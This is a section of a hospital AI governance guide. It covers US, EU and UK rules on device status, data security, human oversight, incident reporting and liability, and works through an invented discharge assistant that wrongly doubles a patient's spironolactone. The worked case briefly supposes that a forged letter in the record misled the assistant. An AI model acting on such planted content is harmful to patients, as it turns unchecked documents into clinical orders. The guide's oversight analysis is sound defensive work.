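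Under a policy introduced in January, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA has not defined that phrase. The discharge assistant may fall outside this policy because it proposes one new dose at a time, when doctors could often defend two or three. It also reads days of monitor data, which might count as analysing a signal. The hospital should get the supplier's written position on whether device rules apply, because security and reporting duties both depend on whether they do.

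In the EU, makers of medical devices must design their software to be secure. The hospital has its own duties under NIS2, a cyber security directive that covers medium-sized and large health care providers. It must manage the risks to its systems, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep services running. EU countries had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but several were late, so a hospital has to check its own country's law.

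### Were patient data protected?

The HIPAA Security Rule of 2003 is still the main US law on hospital cyber security. It requires hospitals and their business associates to assess risks, control access, keep audit records and plan for emergencies. It covers the integrity and availability of electronic patient data as well as confidentiality, so it applies when an intruder changes a dose in a patient's record as well as when one steals a list of names.

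The rule divides its detailed safeguards into "required" and "addressable" ones. A hospital may leave out an addressable safeguard, such as encryption, if it documents why the safeguard is not reasonable and adopts an equivalent where it can. A hospital with one old image viewer can therefore sometimes comply without encryption.

A revision that the US health department proposed in January 2025 would abolish this distinction and require a comprehensive inventory of technology (Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*). Something like the AI inventory would become a legal duty. The department received nearly 5,000 comments (Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). It now classes the revision as a "long-term action" and projects a final decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026 (McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications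 now projected for July 2027* (2026)). It could still narrow the proposal or drop it. In *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), the EHR Association, the health-record suppliers' trade body, welcomes the time "to get the rule right" but warns that the delay has drawbacks.

Managers may confuse this revision with November's changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which the department has finished. Those changes will let patients get their records faster, as Hughes (2026) describes in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, but they do not replace the Security Rule.

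HIPAA also has gaps that matter for AI. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues describe one in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. HIPAA does not restrict the disclosure of data once a hospital has removed patients' identities, although someone could re-identify patients by combining datasets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter because it covers any data from which someone could reasonably identify a patient, and applies to technology companies as well as hospitals.

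### Could a competent person oversee and stop it?

US federal law has no general rule requiring hospitals to name a qualified person to oversee each AI system, but it has required suppliers to disclose information such a person could use. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified record software have had to show users 31 facts about each of their predictive tools, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. This "model card" rule and a linked duty to manage the tools' risks were still in force in early December 2026 but end on 28 December (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

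The office in charge, ONC, removed both duties in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers are the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's tools.

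The objectors have the better argument. A busy doctor will not read about training data, but the clinical governance committee needs to know if a sepsis model was trained only on data from adults. The FDA does not review many of these tools, and a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could still comply with the nondiscrimination rule, which concerns unequal treatment. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that ONC kept its basic privacy, security and quality requirements for record software. A hospital can also limit the loss by saving the current card for every predictive tool before 28 December and writing the same 31 items into its next contract.

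The EU AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but most of the duties do not apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, notice automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system will have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

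These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's stand-alone list, so the earlier date applies. The later date covers AI in medical devices, which probably includes an assistant that proposes medication changes.

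A system already on the market by then will generally escape the new duties unless its design changes significantly. A hospital that buys an assistant in 2027 will therefore have to rely on its contract for a stop function and usable logs. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. For example, patients must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot.

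The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but England has an older clinical safety standard, DCB0160, that serves part of the same purpose. It requires NHS organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The officer keeps a log of hazards and approves the safety case. The standard predates AI agents, but a hospital could apply it to the discharge assistant with little change.

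### Was the incident reported?

One incident can start several deadlines, each with its own trigger:

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach notification | Patients and the US health department | 60 days from discovery; for breaches with fewer than 500 patients, the department can wait for an annual report | In force |
| FDA device reporting | The manufacturer, and the FDA after a death | 10 working days after the hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | In force, for devices only |
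| US critical infrastructure reporting (CIRCIA) | The federal cyber security agency | 72 hours for a major incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force |
| NIS2 | The national authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a report, then a final report within a month | In force through national laws |
| GDPR and its UK version | The data protection authority, and patients if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; patients without undue delay | In force |

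HIPAA's 60 days are an outer limit, and a hospital that knows enough to tell patients after ten days should do so. The hospital in the Otter.ai case took 85 days to report its breach, which would have been too late under HIPAA.

Congress set the CIRCIA deadlines in 2022, but they will not take effect until there is a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it is not yet settled which organisations it will cover (Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026)). UK hospitals that count as essential services must also report serious network incidents within 72 hours. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would require a first notice within 24 hours.

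These rules were mostly written for stolen data and broken networks, so a wrong dose can fall outside all of them. If the assistant misreads a letter and a patient ends up in intensive care, HIPAA requires no notice, because nobody has seen her data without permission. If the assistant is not a medical device, the hospital has no duty to report to the FDA or the manufacturer either. State law may require a report of the injury, but other hospitals that use the same assistant might never hear of it. The hospital should tell the supplier anyway, and ask in writing whether others have reported the same fault.

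### Standards that are not law

Several organisations have published voluntary advice, which a court could still use as evidence of what a careful hospital does. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced the most relevant guide on 1 June. The guide covers older predictive models, generative AI and agents, and deals with threats such as data poisoning and drift. It covers clinical safety only where that overlaps with cyber security, and includes an instruction for hospitals to run a broader programme for everything else. Giving the guide to the IT department would therefore not complete a hospital's AI governance.

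The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal AI governance, protect patient data, monitor the tools they use, train staff and share reports of safety events without naming the hospital. These reports could partly fill the gap in the reporting laws if enough hospitals take part.

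Stokes and Houser (2026), in *AI Governance in Health Information Practice*, suggest building AI oversight into a hospital's existing HIPAA compliance programme. Their framework has five parts: policies, leadership, training, audits and incident response. It would suit a small hospital, which can add AI to an existing committee's agenda more easily than staff a new committee. No trial has tested the framework, and a privacy office may not be the best judge of whether a dose is right.

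In *5 keys to governing the convergence of AI, cybersecurity and clinical risk*, published by the American Hospital Association's trustee service, the security consultant Alabdulkarim usefully suggests that boards check for gaps between the hospital's cyber, malpractice and technology insurance. An insurer that covers data theft may not pay for a wrong dose, and a malpractice insurer may argue that the software was at fault. Alabdulkarim also tells boards to expect more transparency under the model card rule, which ONC has since cut back.

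### What the board sees and what it decides

Alabdulkarim suggests measuring oversight by training completion rates, emergency exercises and documented discussions. These show that people have been busy, but doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice from ChatGPT. A board needs figures that can reveal a loss of control. For the invented hospital, which discharges about 3,900 patients a quarter, a two-page report could contain:

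- every AI system that acts without a person approving each case, with its owner and the date its permission expires
- unapproved tools found since the last report, and how staff found them
- serious errors in the random audits, with the number of drafts audited, and the share of planted errors that doctors caught
- changes to each model, how many came with notice, and whether anyone retested the system
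- the date of the last stop drill, how long it took to stop the assistant, and how long the ward could have continued without it
- each incident, when the hospital learned of it, and whether every notice went out on time

The law already assigns some decisions to the board. Medicare's conditions for hospitals make the governing body legally responsible for how the hospital operates. Under NIS2, an EU hospital's management body must approve and oversee its cyber security measures and take training, and its members can be liable if the hospital breaks the rules.

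Beyond those duties, a board should reserve for itself any decision that exposes patients to a new kind of risk or gives up the hospital's means of control. It should decide whether an AI system may act on patients' care without approval of each case, how much harm it will accept before suspending a system, and whether to fund the fallback. It should also approve any contract that denies the hospital its own logs or makes it pay for the supplier's mistakes. In a ransomware attack, the board or a small group it has named in advance should decide whether to pay the ransom.

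### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Hashimoto and colleagues describe formal precedent on clinical AI as scarce, so their account of liability is mostly a prediction from older law. They expect three parties to face claims.

**The clinician** must meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent colleague would do in the same situation. A surgeon who follows a flawed AI recommendation can be negligent if a prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, and interviews suggest that most surgeons accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". Rejecting the AI's advice may not protect clinicians either. In a public survey cited in the white paper, those who refused an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame than those who accepted it when the patient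 came to harm.

The hospital can be negligent if it chooses an unsuitable system, fails to install updates or keeps using a system that performs badly. It may also have to pay for its employees' negligence, though many US doctors are independent contractors rather than employees.

Developers can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn. If a model has never been tested on children, its developer has to tell the hospital. But developers often use contracts to disclaim liability or shift the cost to the hospital. In 2024, the legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers cover the cost of their own errors.

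One US case about ordinary software shows that a supplier can face a claim over a patient's care even when a doctor entered the order. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a family's claim that the design of the supplier's order-entry system had contributed to a lapse in a patient's monitoring after surgery. The court did not find the software defective.

EU patients will soon have a clearer way to claim against the supplier. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software and AI as products. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. The supplier cannot use a contract with the hospital to avoid a patient's claim. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so an older assistant may fall under the old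 rules.

### Whether a signature should settle it

The simplest approach is to hold the doctor who signs the assistant's medication changes responsible for them. She is the only person involved who has met the patient, and everyone else relies on her signature as confirmation that the change is safe to act on. A patient should not have to sue three companies to find out who made the decision. Doctors would also have less reason to read the drafts if signing them carried no responsibility.

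A supplier would probably add that it instructs doctors to verify every draft, that it cannot see the patient, and that the hospital chose the settings and the workload. The hospital might reply that the supplier built the model, changed it in November and holds the only full logs. It might add that no hospital can inspect billions of weights, and that it trained its doctors and gave them the right to refuse.

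Both replies are partly right, but neither shows that the doctor could have caught the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The white paper's test for negligence depends on what a prudent surgeon would have recognised. If the screen hid the kidney result, or a forged letter matched everything else in the record, a careful doctor might also have signed, so this doctor would not be negligent under that test.

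A supplier's argument that doctors should have checked a recommendation is weakest when the supplier has relied on the decision support exemption, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for the recommendation. If the supplier told the FDA that doctors could check the reasoning but gave them a screen that does not show it, the supplier cannot fairly blame them for failing to check.

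A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it could know and change. The doctor would answer for errors she could have found with the information and time she had. The hospital would answer for the screen settings, the staffing and the decision to keep using the assistant, and the supplier would answer for the model and its updates. This rule is harder to apply than relying on a signature, and it could leave a patient with three parties blaming each other. The hospital could prevent that by agreeing to compensate the patient first and then recovering the supplier's share under the contract.

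### One wrong medication change

Suppose the assistant reads the scanned letter in the heart patient's record and prepares a change that doubles her spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Her last blood test showed that her kidneys were failing. The doctor signs at 11:40, on the ninth of twelve discharges due by noon. Five days later the woman returns with a dangerous heart rhythm. The following records would show whether the hospital had kept control:

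| Ability | Record | What it would show | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | The letter and the log of what the model read | Whether the dose came from the letter, and whether the letter was genuine | IT security, and the family doctor who supposedly sent it |
| Know | Version history and notices of change | Whether the model had changed since the last test | Supplier and IT security |
| Limit | The assistant's written permissions and the approval gate's log | Whether it was allowed to prepare this change | Clinical manager and IT security |
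| Correct | The draft as it appeared on the screen, with the times she opened and signed it | Whether she could see the kidney result, and how long she had | Record supplier, then the doctor herself |
| Correct | Earlier refusals, audits and fault reports | Whether anyone had already seen this error | Clinical manager and supplier |
| Stop | The on-call log and the last drill report | Whether staff could have stopped the assistant after an earlier warning | Duty manager |
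| Account | The incident file and copies of all notices | When the hospital knew, and whom it told | Compliance officer |
| Account | The contract, risk assessment and board minutes | Who accepted the risk, and on what evidence | Hospital lawyer and board secretary |

Who is most responsible depends on the findings. If the kidney result was shown next to the proposed dose, the doctor is mostly responsible, though the hospital is still responsible for the noon target. If an update the night before had removed the result from the screen without notice, the supplier is most responsible. If two other patients had received the same kind of change that week, the hospital had already reached its own threshold for restricting the assistant, and the clinical manager would have to explain why the assistant was still preparing medication changes.

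The logs may not show why the model chose that dose. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* warns that an opaque model can prevent investigators from finding the cause of an error, so the same failure may happen again. Even then, the hospital can show what the assistant read and proposed, and can stop the assistant from preparing changes to that drug.

The hospital's record of how often doctors overrode the assistant could also show a court whether they normally corrected its medication changes or just signed them. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI that screens requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The public learned this because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced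 their release.

All these records must still be available if a patient brings a negligence claim. Patients often have two or three years to do so, and longer if the patient is a child, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for this purpose. The hospital should keep its copy of the assistant's logs for as long as it keeps the patient's record.
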